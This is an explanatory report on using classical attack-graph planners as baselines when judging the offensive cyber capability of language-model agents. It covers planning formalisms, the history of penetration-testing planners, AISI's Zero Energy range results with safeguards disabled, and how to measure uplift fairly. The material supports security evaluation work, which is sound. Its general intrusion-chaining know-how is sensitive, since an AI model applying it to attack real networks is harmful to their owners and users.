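# Attack-graph planners as baselines for judging the offensive cyber capability of language models

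## Attack planners, language-model agents and the question of uplift

An attack planner is a program that searches a formal model of a computer network for a sequence of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal, such as control of a particular machine. It contains no language model. Its users are mostly defenders. A network's owner commissions a penetration test, which is a friendly attack meant to expose weaknesses, and the planner automates part of the human tester's thinking. The security industry has used planners commercially since 2010, as Hoffmann noted in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015).

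Language models have since begun to carry out whole intrusions on test networks. They do so as language-model agents, which means that the model issues actions through software tools, reads the results and continues without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published a case on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into Zero Energy, a hardened imitation of a company network, and reached the goal in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. AISI had planted no route for them to find. (It had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result describes what the models are able to do, which may be more than the public can get them to do.)

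An official or a developer's safety team that has to act on this result needs to know whether it is new, because software that chains attack steps together has existed for decades. The agents' success alone does not show whether a planner could also have got through Zero Energy, or which part of the work would have stopped it. If a planner could have succeeded, the agents repeated, at some expense, what a search program could already do. If not, it matters a good deal which part it could not do.

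### Attack steps as preconditions and effects

An intruder seldom starts on the machine that holds what they want. They gain a foothold on one machine, use it to reach or learn something they couldn't before, and repeat the process. Scanning programs list each machine's weaknesses, but such a list understates the danger because two flaws that look minor separately may combine to form a route. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) describes how analysts combine the scans with information about which machines can reach which to draw an attack graph, a diagram of how attack steps in a network can follow from one another. Each path through the graph ends in something the owner wants to prevent. At the time, people mostly drew attack graphs by hand, and one from a team of testers at Sandia National Laboratories ran from floor to ceiling and wall to wall.

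(The term is a loose one. Some authors use "attack graph" for the set of possible steps and their links, others for a map of every situation that any ordering of the steps could produce, as *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) points out.)

To build or search such a graph, a program needs a description of each step that it can manipulate. This usually consists of preconditions, which must be true before an intruder can take the step, and effects, which become true after it. Sheyner and Wing divide both into conditions on the intruder (what they know, and what privileges they hold on each machine) and conditions on the network (its connections, services and vulnerabilities). *Safety Graph* (2026), which deals with computer-controlled physical equipment, still defines an attack by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

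Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions, use the same notation for problems that have nothing to do with security. *SPEAR* (2025), which applies planning to networks, gives the standard definition. A planning problem is a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of facts that can each be true or false, $A$ the available actions, $I$ the situation at the start, and $G$ the facts that must hold at the end. Each action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, a set of facts it makes true, $add(a)$, and a set it makes false, $del(a)$. If all of $pre(a)$ holds in the current state $s$, the action leads to the state

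$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state containing everything in $G$. People commonly write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which general-purpose planners accept as input, so the same planner can route delivery trucks or look for attacks.

### Three machines, searched by hand

Suppose a network has three machines, A, B and C. The intruder controls A and wants to control C. Four facts describe everything that can change: *control-A*, *control-B*, *control-C*, and *key-C*, meaning that the intruder holds a key to C. There are three possible steps.

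| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross to B | *control-A* | *control-B* |
| Find the key | *control-B* | *key-C* |
| Open C | *control-B*, *key-C* | *control-C* |

At the start, only *control-A* is true, and the only one of the three steps the planner can use is crossing to B. That makes *control-B* true as well. Opening C would reach the goal, but only half of its preconditions hold because the key is missing. The planner can find the key, which makes *key-C* true and opening C possible. The plan is to cross to B, find the key and open C. A planner could also work backwards from *control-C*, finding the step that produces it, then what that step needs, and so on until it reaches something already true.

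Four true-or-false facts allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which the intruder can reach only four. A hundred facts allow about 10³⁰, far too many to list. A program can avoid listing them because none of the steps in the table makes a fact false. Hoffmann observes that security models commonly share this property, on the reasoning that an intruder who has gained a password or a machine does not usually lose it again. In such a model, a program can keep applying every step whose preconditions hold until nothing new becomes true. The goal is then either among the facts it has collected or out of reach. The commercial model that Hoffmann describes is simpler still, because every step is a hop from a machine the intruder controls to a neighbouring one. Finding the lowest-cost attack on a single target then amounts to finding the shortest route on a map.

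Putting the steps of an intrusion in order sounds like the clever part, but it can take little computation. The harder work comes before the planner starts, when somebody has to find out that B holds a key, that the key fits C, and that A can reach B, and turn all of this into named facts. Any guarantee a planner offers covers only those facts, not the network itself. If whoever wrote the model overlooked the key, the planner would report that C is safe when it isn't. If the key on B had expired, the planner would still return the three-step plan, and the last step would fail.

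### The same network for a language-model agent

A language-model agent placed on machine A with the same goal starts with no table and no information that B exists. It receives the raw text output of the programs it runs, and most of that text is irrelevant. The agent has to work out from this text that another machine exists and may have a way in, then try to get in and judge from the response whether it succeeded. On B it has to recognise that one string among a great many files is a key, and form some idea of what the key opens. Each result goes back into the model, which chooses the next action and carries it out.

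The agent's list of steps is also open-ended. A planner can only select from the actions in $A$, while an agent can write a program that nobody supplied. This seems to have mattered in Zero Energy. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), an account of AISI's technical report, the models tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. If that description is right, much of the difficulty lay in inventing steps, which a search over a fixed list cannot do. The account describes behaviour, though, and a planner given a complete model of Zero Energy might well find the route in moments, but someone would first have to discover the steps and write them down.

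GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A language-model agent also relies on a scaffold, software that supplies tools, memory and sometimes a division of labour among several copies of the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on an earlier AISI test in which the scaffold provided a collection of security tools and condensed the record of past actions, so that a run could continue for up to 100 million tokens. Success under such conditions depends on both the model and the scaffold. Separating their contributions requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its effect.

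Planners have surrounding software too. Core Impact, the commercial product in Hoffmann's account, scans the network before it plans, picks the most plausible configuration for each machine and passes that to the planner in PDDL. A conventional program therefore does some of the work of interpreting the network. Hoffmann adds that the planning is mainly useful for finding attacks and pointing security staff to them, rather than for executing them. An agent could be compared with the planner alone or with the whole product. The right choice depends on which better matches the agent's conditions, and it can change the result.

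### Where a test takes place, and what the attacker knows

The word "network" covers very different things in this literature. A simulated network is an abstract program in which attack steps succeed or fail by rule, and no real software comes under attack. The three-machine table is nearly one already: a few lines of code could keep track of the four facts and announce which steps had worked. An emulated network is an isolated set of virtual machines running real software, where a step works only if the software actually gives way. A cyber range is an emulated network built for training or testing attackers and defenders. Zero Energy is a cyber range. (AISI and the press both call it "simulated", in the everyday sense that the company is fictional. Its Windows systems are real.)

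Ranges differ in how much their designers know about the attack path. AISI describes its ranges as networks in which experts have arranged the vulnerabilities into a sequence. The Last Ones contains a chain of 32 steps in 9 milestones, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. The designers know every step, so they could in principle write the chain out as a planning problem, but they had no such chain for Zero Energy.

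Ranges also leave out much of what an intruder would meet in practice. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zorz reports that Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines but had no security team or incident response. It is also small, with no real users or cloud services. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

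Testing on a live organisation removes most of these doubts but raises new ones, because the network's owners depend on it and no two organisations are alike. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, from December 2025, describes an agent system, ARTEMIS, that found critical vulnerabilities in a real, hardened environment over ten hours without human oversight. Its underlying models are now at least a generation old.

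How much the attacker knows at the start is separate from where the test happens. In a white-box test the attacker receives the network's layout and weaknesses in advance, while in a black-box test it has to discover them. Hoffmann's commercial model is white-box because its input includes the connections and the configuration of every machine. The Zero Energy agents received only an objective, so that test was black-box. Even if a planner in a white-box test and an agent in a black-box test take control of the same machine, they have done different amounts of work.

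### Capability and uplift

AISI's test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. Such evaluations range from single well-defined tasks to complete attacks. In September 2026, the security company Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of OpenAI's model. The model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once. On another suite, CyScenarioBench, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

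The 27% is a baseline, a result from another method on the same task that helps us interpret the 59%. Without a baseline, 59% could mean that the model is strong or that the tasks are easy. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor measures progress between two language models, but it doesn't show whether a program from 2010 could have done the same. Testing that requires a planner as the baseline.

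Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. A claim that a model succeeded is about capability, not uplift. People use "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has applied it to changes between one model version and the next, a comparison that does not involve an attacker.

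Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give the idea a usable form. They ask for at least three measurements on the same task: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Uplift is the ratio

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people alone}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. If people score zero without the model but above zero with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have.

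Everything then depends on what "alone" includes. Vaccaro and colleagues count search engines, public documents and "commodity software already available", and an attack planner on the market plausibly belongs in that last group. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say that 16 of 20 attackers complete an intrusion with a model's help. If 2 of 20 manage it with a search engine, the uplift is 8. If 14 of 20 manage it once they also have a planner, the uplift is about 1.1. The model's capability is identical in both cases. (Vaccaro and colleagues offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect, so the choice of control group alone could carry a model across such a line.)

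The planner might also make no difference to the control group, because someone has to describe the network to it, and an outsider who does not know the network cannot. Running a planner and an agent side by side therefore shows whether the agent's capability is new, not how much uplift it gives. A model that can do only what a planner can could still give large uplift to people who could never have written the planner's input, while an expert team might gain little from a model with a new capability if the team already had it.

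Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, show how much the two measurements can differ. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI models from 2025. The estimates of uplift for complete attack chains were mostly not statistically significant, and nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with a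 little human help when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anybody who can install the agent can now carry out such attacks. That seems right for these challenges, because if people almost never succeed on the harder ones and the agent always does, a person who can start the agent gains roughly the difference. But they infer this from the agent's results, without testing a new group of participants. The participants in the trial had also used their models as chatbots, so the difference between the two studies reflects both better models and a different way of using them. All the comparisons are with people who had no AI, and how a planner would have done on the same challenges remains an open question.

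Developers' rules differ on which of the two claims counts. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires added safeguards or other action. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming Astra model, which is a statement about the model by itself. A developer's threshold quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead requires "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, which on a plain reading include public attack planners.

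## What attack planners achieved before language models

In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories proposed an early design for a program that draws attack graphs automatically. The program takes three inputs. Attack templates list generic steps and the conditions each one needs, a configuration file describes the machines and their connections, and an attacker profile describes what the intruder starts with, such as a toolkit or physical access to an office. The program matches the templates against the other two inputs and links the matching steps to form the graph.

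Its output is a set of paths that are cheap or promising for the attacker. Suppose step $i$ on a path succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The whole path then succeeds with probability $\prod_i p_i$, and the likeliest path is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p_i .$$

When each step has a probability of success, finding the attack most likely to succeed is a shortest-path problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A path of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time (73% overall) beats a path of two steps that each succeed half the time (25% overall). The probabilities would come from polling experts or from experiments. Phillips and Swiler did not trust them enough to rely on the single best path, so they wanted all the paths that were nearly as good.

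All this was still a design. Phillips and Swiler had not generated a graph of realistic size, by which they meant one built from 10 or 20 templates. They reported no running times and did not attack any machines.

### Listing every state

In a 2002 paper reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), Oleg Sheyner and colleagues had a working program that generated attack graphs. It used a model checker, a tool engineers normally use to find design faults in circuits and communication protocols. The user supplies a description of a system and a property that should always hold, and the checker looks for a sequence of events that breaks the property. Sheyner's team described a network by hand and chose the property that an intruder never gains full control of a certain machine without setting off an alarm. Any sequence that breaks this property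 is an attack. Ordinary checkers stop after finding one, so the team modified theirs to keep every state from which the intruder could still succeed. The resulting graph contains every attack possible in the team's description of the network.

Both of their networks existed only as models. The first had two target machines, a firewall, an intrusion detector and four kinds of attack step. Its description took 91 bits, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states, although only 101 were reachable. The program took about 5 seconds to run. The team then added two machines, four kinds of attack step, several vulnerabilities and more flexible firewall settings. The number of reachable states rose to 6,190 and the running time to 2 hours. Checking took 5 minutes of that, and constructing the graph, which had 68,364 edges, took the rest.

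The team also showed how a defender could use the result. In a variant of the small network, adding one sensor between the two targets cut the intruder's best chance of finishing undetected from 0.2 to 0.025. Both figures depend on detection rates that the team assigned arbitrarily.

### Assuming that attackers never lose access

A graph of states needs a separate node for each combination of facts that an intruder can bring about, so 20 yes-or-no facts can require up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 nodes. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided this exponential growth by assuming that attackers never lose access they have already gained (summarised in Lippmann and Ingols, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, 2005).

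The program then needs only the single growing list of facts described earlier. Every useful pass through the steps adds at least one fact, so 20 facts allow at most 20 useful passes. With 50 steps, that comes to about 1,000 checks instead of a million states. In general, $n$ facts and $m$ steps require about $n \times m$ checks, where a graph of states may need $2^n$ nodes. The number of steps also stays manageable, because $N$ machines and $E$ exploits give at most $N(N-1)E$ steps if every exploit leads from one machine to another. The work therefore grows polynomially, meaning that it rises with a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each new fact.

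In the three-machine network from the previous section, suppose that searching B for the key crashes B for good. The intruder gains *key-C* but loses *control-B*, and opening C requires both at once, so the intruder can never take C. A program that only collects facts would still list both and wrongly report that the intruder can take C. As long as preconditions only require facts to be true, ignoring losses can add false attacks but cannot hide real ones. A path from such a program is therefore not yet evidence that an attacker could complete it.

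Lippmann and Ingols, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, point out that the method cannot represent attacks meant to knock out a service. It also depends on working out in advance which machines can reach which, so it misses attacks in which an intruder takes over a firewall and changes its rules.

Ammann and colleagues demonstrated their algorithm by hand on an invented network of 3 machines with 6 vulnerabilities. They reported no running time and carried out no attacks. Although the algorithm's running time grows polynomially, they expected the method to work for at most hundreds of machines. Lippmann and Ingols found that by 2005 no published system had analysed more than 20 machines. Their own laboratory's program analysed 17 in under 90 seconds, with attack depth limited to three. They noted that large organisations would want the same analysis for 10,000 to 100,000 machines.

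MulVAL, which Xinming Ou and colleagues introduced in 2005, expresses this kind of reasoning as logical rules. It takes known vulnerabilities, machine configurations and permitted connections, and produces derivations showing how an intruder could reach a goal. In 2006 the group had it produce a graph with nodes for facts and steps instead of whole network states, so the graph grows only polynomially. MulVAL does not carry out attacks, and *AEGIS* (2026) describes it as working from existing vulnerability data without checking that anyone can exploit the flaws.

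### General-purpose planners

A defender can find out whether an attack exists without building a graph of every attack. *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) described a network in PDDL and used an off-the-shelf planner, Metric-FF, to find one attack at a time. Hoffmann, who wrote Metric-FF, later wrote the survey of the field.

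Metric-FF searches forward from the starting situation. It estimates each situation's distance to the goal by solving an easier problem in which no step ever makes a fact false. This again assumes that attackers lose nothing, but only to guide the search. The actual plan has to account for every loss in the model. The planner first tries a fast search that follows the estimates. If this fails, it uses a slower one that finds a plan whenever the model contains one.

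Boddy and colleagues modelled a malicious employee who wants to read a secret document. Their network had four machines and a firewall, but the model also included rooms, door locks and trusting colleagues, because an insider can read a screen over somebody's shoulder. The model had 56 actions, and a typical problem contained 200 to 300 facts. They ran the planner, blocked the attack it found and ran it again. After they had blocked seven attacks, the planner found no others. They then made the system administrator malicious too, and the planner found two more. Nobody carried out any of the nine plans, which had between 18 and 44 steps and took between 0.67 and 4.77 seconds to find.

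How well this scaled depended less on the length of the attack than on how the actions were written. Metric-FF generates every concrete version of every action before it searches. An action with nine parameters, and three possible values for each, has 3⁹ = 19,683 versions. Boddy and colleagues therefore split large actions into smaller ones with fewer parameters. When they enlarged the model from 83 objects to 231 (counting people, files and programs as well as machines), the number of versions rose from 7,433 to 199,932. The time taken rose from 0.64 seconds to 157 seconds, and much of the increase occurred because the computer ran out of memory and used its disk.

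Boddy and colleagues claimed that their approach was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, citing the 2-hour model-checking run. This is somewhat unfair to the model checker, which produced every attack in its model while Metric-FF produced one. The two programs also never ran on the same network, and Boddy and colleagues say that they made no head-to-head comparison. They had also adjusted their model by hand to suit the planner's fast search. Security experts who reviewed the model thought its level of detail was about right but its network was too small. A real network would need a model about ten times as large, according to informal estimates.

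Other planning researchers took up the problem. The field's international competition used a problem of this kind as a benchmark in 2008 and 2011, according to *AI Planning*, Torralba and Croitoru's lecture notes from Saarland University.

The strongest scaling results come from Core Security, the company behind the penetration-testing tool Core Impact. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes the company's system as it stood in 2010. The system translates Core Impact's exploits and its record of the network into PDDL, passes both to a planner, and sends the plan back to Core Impact for execution. Core Impact had about 700 exploits at the time. Nearly 300 of them worked remotely and were included in the model. Each needed a separate action for every operating system it worked on, which gave about 1,800 actions and up to 28,000 lines of PDDL.

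Researchers tested two planners, Metric-FF and SGPlan. SGPlan divides a problem into parts, solves each with a modified Metric-FF and combines the answers. On an ordinary desktop computer, it found an attack in a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds, using less than 4 gigabytes of memory. Planning time grew faster than the number of machines. Doubling the number of available exploits from 120 to 240 increased planning time by 163% for Metric-FF and 124% for SGPlan.

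Deeper attacks were less of a problem. With 120 machines and 20 successive hops through captured machines, the plans ran to more than 60 steps, but memory use stayed constant and planning time rose slowly as the depth increased. SGPlan's method of splitting the problem stopped helping when the plan had to reach many targets. Metric-FF alone planned the capture of half the machines in a 200-machine network in under 6 seconds.

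In 2010, a planner on a desktop computer could already order more than 60 attack steps, so a long chain of steps does not by itself show that language models have a new ability. The 480-machine run was easier than its size suggests, because it required only a single hop beyond the attacker's starting point. The large networks were simulated and built from four types of machine, with small random differences between the servers. The planner also received the network's layout, operating systems and open ports before it began.

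### Planning without a full map

According to *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), a PDDL formulation that uses the same two planners is white-box because the problem definition supplies all the components and connections. Core Security's tool got much of this information by scanning the network beforehand. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann object that such scanning takes a lot of time, generates a lot of traffic, and still leaves some machines' configurations uncertain.

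One response was to assign each exploit a probability of success. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013) found the earlier PDDL approaches limited and turned to attacks with uncertain outcomes in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*. However, if the same protection blocks two exploits, the failure of one makes the other less likely to work. A human attacker would notice this, but independent probabilities don't account for it.

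The 2012 paper models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner cannot observe the network's true state $s$ directly, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, starting from an initial belief $b_0$. Each action carries a penalty and produces an observation, which the planner uses to update its belief. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything seen so far. Scanning is treated like any other action, and is worth its penalty only if the result could change what the attacker does next.

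The paper's running example has a single target worth 100 points, and each action costs 10. At one point an exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it is worth

$$100 \times 0.20 - 10 = 10 .$$

If another exploit has already failed, the protection is probably on, and the chance of success drops to about 5%. The expected value is then $100 \times 0.05 - 10 = -5$, so the policy stops attacking this machine. A classical plan cannot adapt like this because it is fixed in advance on the assumption that everything is known.

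Using a POMDP greatly reduces the size of the network a planner can handle. The single machine in the example, with two vulnerable programs and a protection that is either on or off, already needs 20 states. If each of $M$ machines can be in $C$ configurations, the network has on the order of $C^M$ states, so ten such machines would have about 10¹³. Hoffmann reports in his survey that models of more than one machine were infeasible in these experiments. Sarraute and his co-authors therefore solved a POMDP for one machine at a time and combined the answers, first into attacks on subnetworks and then into an attack on the whole network. Their approximations never overstate the value of an attack. They report that this method was vastly faster than solving a single POMDP for the whole network, with a small loss in quality.

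Even this model treats the network's layout and firewall rules as known. Its initial belief assumes that the tester had perfect knowledge at the last test and that software has been updated at random since then. This might suit a company that tests itself every month, but it hardly suits an outsider. Hoffmann thought the question of where a realistic initial belief should come from was wide open.

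His survey also proposes an intermediate model, a Markov decision process (MDP) without the hidden state. It represents the attacker's uncertainty in the outcomes of actions, so an exploit works with some probability. The planner no longer has to track beliefs, which takes a lot of computation, but the model also no longer represents why an exploit fails. Unless the model forbids repetition, the planner could keep trying the same exploit, although the exploit would normally fail again on an unchanged machine.

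*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) proposed another approach between full knowledge and POMDPs. A contingent plan is a tree that can include a scan and continue differently depending on which operating system the scan finds. This lets the attacker react to what it learns, which a classical plan does not allow. It leaves out the step of weighing every possible state by its probability, which takes up much of the computing time in a POMDP. The tree still has to cover the possible scan results, so it takes more computation than a single sequence of steps.

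### From plans to real machines

The figures so far are mostly about time spent thinking. The table sets them beside what each project did to real software.

| Method | Source | Largest case | Planning time | Real machines attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack templates, 1998 | Phillips and Swiler | Small illustration | None given | No |
| Model checking, 2002 | Longstaff and Wing | 5 machines, counting the intruder's | 2 hours, for all attacks | No |
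| Collecting facts, 2002 | Lippmann and Ingols | 3 machines, by hand | None given | No |
| Metric-FF, 2005 | Boddy and colleagues | 231 objects | 157 seconds, for one attack | No |
| SGPlan, 2010 | Lucangeli Obes and colleagues | 480 simulated machines | 25 seconds, for one attack | Yes, in other tests |

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues ran their plans, exploits included, on a test bench, which showed that a planner without a language model could direct an attack on real software. But they measured how fast the planner worked, not how often its plans succeeded, and they acknowledge that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. Their test therefore provides no success rate to compare with a language model agent's.

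Other planning research seldom got this far. *HARMer* (2020), a project to automate attacks on a real network, found that only a few of the proposed planning strategies had ever driven an automated red team (a group that imitates an attacker to test defences). *AEGIS* notes that an action takes milliseconds in a simulation but a real exploit can take minutes, so a method that learns by trying thousands of sequences becomes very slow.

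Caldera, from the American non-profit MITRE, is the best-known exception. It grew out of mid-2010s research on automating a red team's work after the initial break-in. Its steps had preconditions and effects, like other planners', but it did not need a complete map of the network at the start. It planned with the facts it had, carried out a step on a real machine, recorded what the step revealed and planned again. This loop made it more like a language-model agent than Core Security's planner was, and researchers have since compared it with such agents on emulated networks. Later public versions, also called Caldera, do much less planning than the original research system. They usually work through a list of techniques that the operator has chosen, running each one when the facts it needs are available. Lore, a later tool from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, also automates a red team's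 actions against real systems.

ChainReactor (2024) plans attacks within a single machine. It looks for ways an intruder with an ordinary account could gain full control, including chains in which some steps are harmless by themselves. Software collects facts about the machine's programs and settings and turns them into PDDL, so the input describes a real system. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) notes that people have to execute the plans, and that such approaches treat the target as static and its responses as certain.

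Security testers now routinely use the simplest kind of planning. Most large companies manage their Windows accounts and machines through Active Directory, a database of who may do what. Testers load these permissions into tools such as BloodHound and search for the shortest path from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Few people would call this search artificial intelligence, but it is essentially the same computation that Hoffmann found underlying Core Security's commercial model.

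### What people supplied by hand

People had written the attack steps in every one of these systems. Phillips and Swiler hoped that their graph would reveal new attacks, but it could only reveal new combinations of templates that somebody had already entered. Software generated the PDDL for Core Security's planner by translating exploits that the company's staff had written, tested and labelled with the exact systems each exploit worked on.

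Writing the steps takes time. Lippmann and Ingols cite an estimate that an analyst needs 10 minutes to 2 hours to work out the preconditions and effects of one vulnerability. At that rate, 300 exploits would take 50 to 600 hours. Adding a step can also mean revising existing ones. Boddy and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can recover secrets from temporary storage on a disk. To add this ability properly, the modeller has to revisit every existing action that might leave a secret there.

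A network can look safe because the planner's model omits some of an attacker's options. Lippmann and Ingols describe a tool that recommended removing a certain file-copying program because the attack in its model depended on it. The modeller had included only that one way of moving the file, but a real intruder would have had many others.

Software could gather more of the facts about the network, but not all of them. Firewalls may contain hundreds or thousands of rules, and a scan from one address tests only a few, so it can miss many of the connections allowed between machines. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues had to give their translation program extra information about connections for a similar reason. Planners that modeled uncertainty also needed people to supply probabilities for exploits and software updates, which nobody had good data on.

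Most existing approaches still assume a hand-built PDDL model, according to *CVE2AP* (2026), which uses a language model to write the planner's input from descriptions of vulnerabilities. In *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration*, a planning paper from October 2026, the researchers defined the objects, facts and actions themselves, based on their analysis of what intruders do once inside a machine.

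## Choosing a baseline that faces the same task

Most of the planners described above received a finished description of a network and returned a list of steps, while a language-model agent receives an objective and has to do everything else. Before comparing the two, an evaluator needs to establish which parts of the intrusion each one carried out and under what conditions.

### Planner, executor and perceptor

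In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Lingzhi Wang and colleagues divide an automated intrusion system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor. The planner identifies which actions are possible now and selects the one most worth taking. The executor turns that action into a concrete command and runs it on a real machine. The perceptor converts the result, such as a tool's output or an error message, into a form the planner can use.

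In the three-machine network, the planner decides that an intruder who controls B should look for the key, and the executor carries out the search. The perceptor then has to recognise that one line of the output is a key and record the fact *key-C*. If the perceptor misses that line, the planner will never open C, however good its planning.

A classical planner supplies only the planner. Of the ten systems that Wang and colleagues classify, ChainReactor is the only one with an ordinary classical planner, and people carry out its plans. Somebody also has to write rules that translate raw output into the planner's facts, or give that job to a language model. An agent built around a language model may not need a separate perceptor at all, because the model reads the raw text. (CheckMate, the system that Wang and colleagues built themselves, joins a modified classical planner to language models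 that execute and interpret, so its results cannot stand in for a planner's.)

Conventional software can fill all three roles, as Core Impact does, so a comparison should state which of them the planner's side covered.

### What has to match

Researchers state the attacker's starting knowledge more often than any other condition. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare language-model systems only on black-box tests, on the grounds that white-box tests differ in their objectives, inputs and methods of evaluation. They place grey-box tests between the two, since the attacker has partial knowledge, such as an employee's. Skandylas and Asplund sort earlier work in the same way in *Automated Penetration Testing*, and they class as white-box even the Core Security planners that reason about uncertainty.

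It is harder to give the agent and the planner the same actions. Wang and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents the same initial prompt and let them use any tool in a standard Linux distribution for security testers. A planner on the same computer could use only the tools that somebody had encoded as actions. Taking tools away from the agent does not make the two equal. When Peng and colleagues reduced one system's set of tools, its score hardly changed. Systems that lack a specialised tool tend to write Python code instead, although this helps little on hard tasks. An evaluator can at least record what each side had at the start and what the agent made for itself.

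Some systems propose actions but cannot carry them out. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested one such system, PentestGPT, by typing in the commands it recommended. A person typing commands can easily fix a bad one without noticing that this changes the result. Wang and colleagues therefore let the human operator choose default options, run the commands provided and report what happened, but not contribute any knowledge. The same rule would suit a planner that only returns plans. A person could carry out each step as written, and the run would end if a step failed and the planner had no alternative. Human repair is not a problem in simulators such as NASim, which much of the planning research uses.

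Both sides also need the same goal and the same way of scoring it. Singer and colleagues use three measures over five trials. *Success* means the attacker obtained at least one critical asset in at least one trial, *Reliability* is the number of trials in which it obtained any, and *TotalAcquisition* is the share of all critical assets that it obtained across the trials. If a network's critical assets are 25 databases and an attacker steals one of them in only one trial, it achieves Success but scores one out of five for Reliability and 4% for TotalAcquisition.

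Counting the best of several trials also favours systems that behave differently each time. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67 .$$

A planner that always makes the same choices gains nothing from repeated runs if the network also responds the same way each time. Also reporting the success rate per run would remove most of this problem.

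When agents are scored by intermediate steps, a list of expected steps can fail to credit an agent that reaches the same result with a newer tool, as Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*. They recommend defining progress by results. This matters even more when a planner is the baseline, because evaluators may be tempted to use the planner's own route as the answer key and mark down an agent that found another.

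Limits on time and money vary widely. Among the 18 language-model prototypes that Happe and Cito reviewed, caps on a run ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours, and only about half of the papers reported a cap. Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes per trial and reported a maximum cost of about $15. Wang and colleagues stopped any single step that stalled for two hours. Conventional tools also have limits, sometimes in default settings that are easy to miss. Happe and Cito cite the web application scanner ZAP, whose automatic baseline scan stops after one minute unless the user changes the setting. An evaluator who overlooks this default will get a very weak baseline.

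Evaluators forget human preparation more easily than any other condition. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes an add-on for Caldera that contains no language model. Given a range of network addresses and a goal, the program took over a Windows network of three machines in about 12.5 minutes. It could use Caldera's library of over 1,700 actions, but the researchers had added 22 of their own, including ones the goal required. They had also written short sequences for gaining the first foothold, and the target had deliberately weak settings, with its antivirus software switched off.

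The 12.5 minutes include none of that preparation. At the rate Lippmann and Ingols cite, describing 22 actions would take roughly 4 to 44 hours, not counting the time needed to write the code that carries them out.

Language-model agents need preparation too. Singer and colleagues developed the prompt for their strongest language-model baseline with an expert at a leading AI company. Such work doesn't always improve results, though. Peng and colleagues compared 13 specialised systems with two general coding agents that had minimal prompts, all using the same underlying model, and the coding agents outscored most of the specialised systems. An evaluator should count the hours spent preparing both the planner and the agent, including hours that didn't improve the results.

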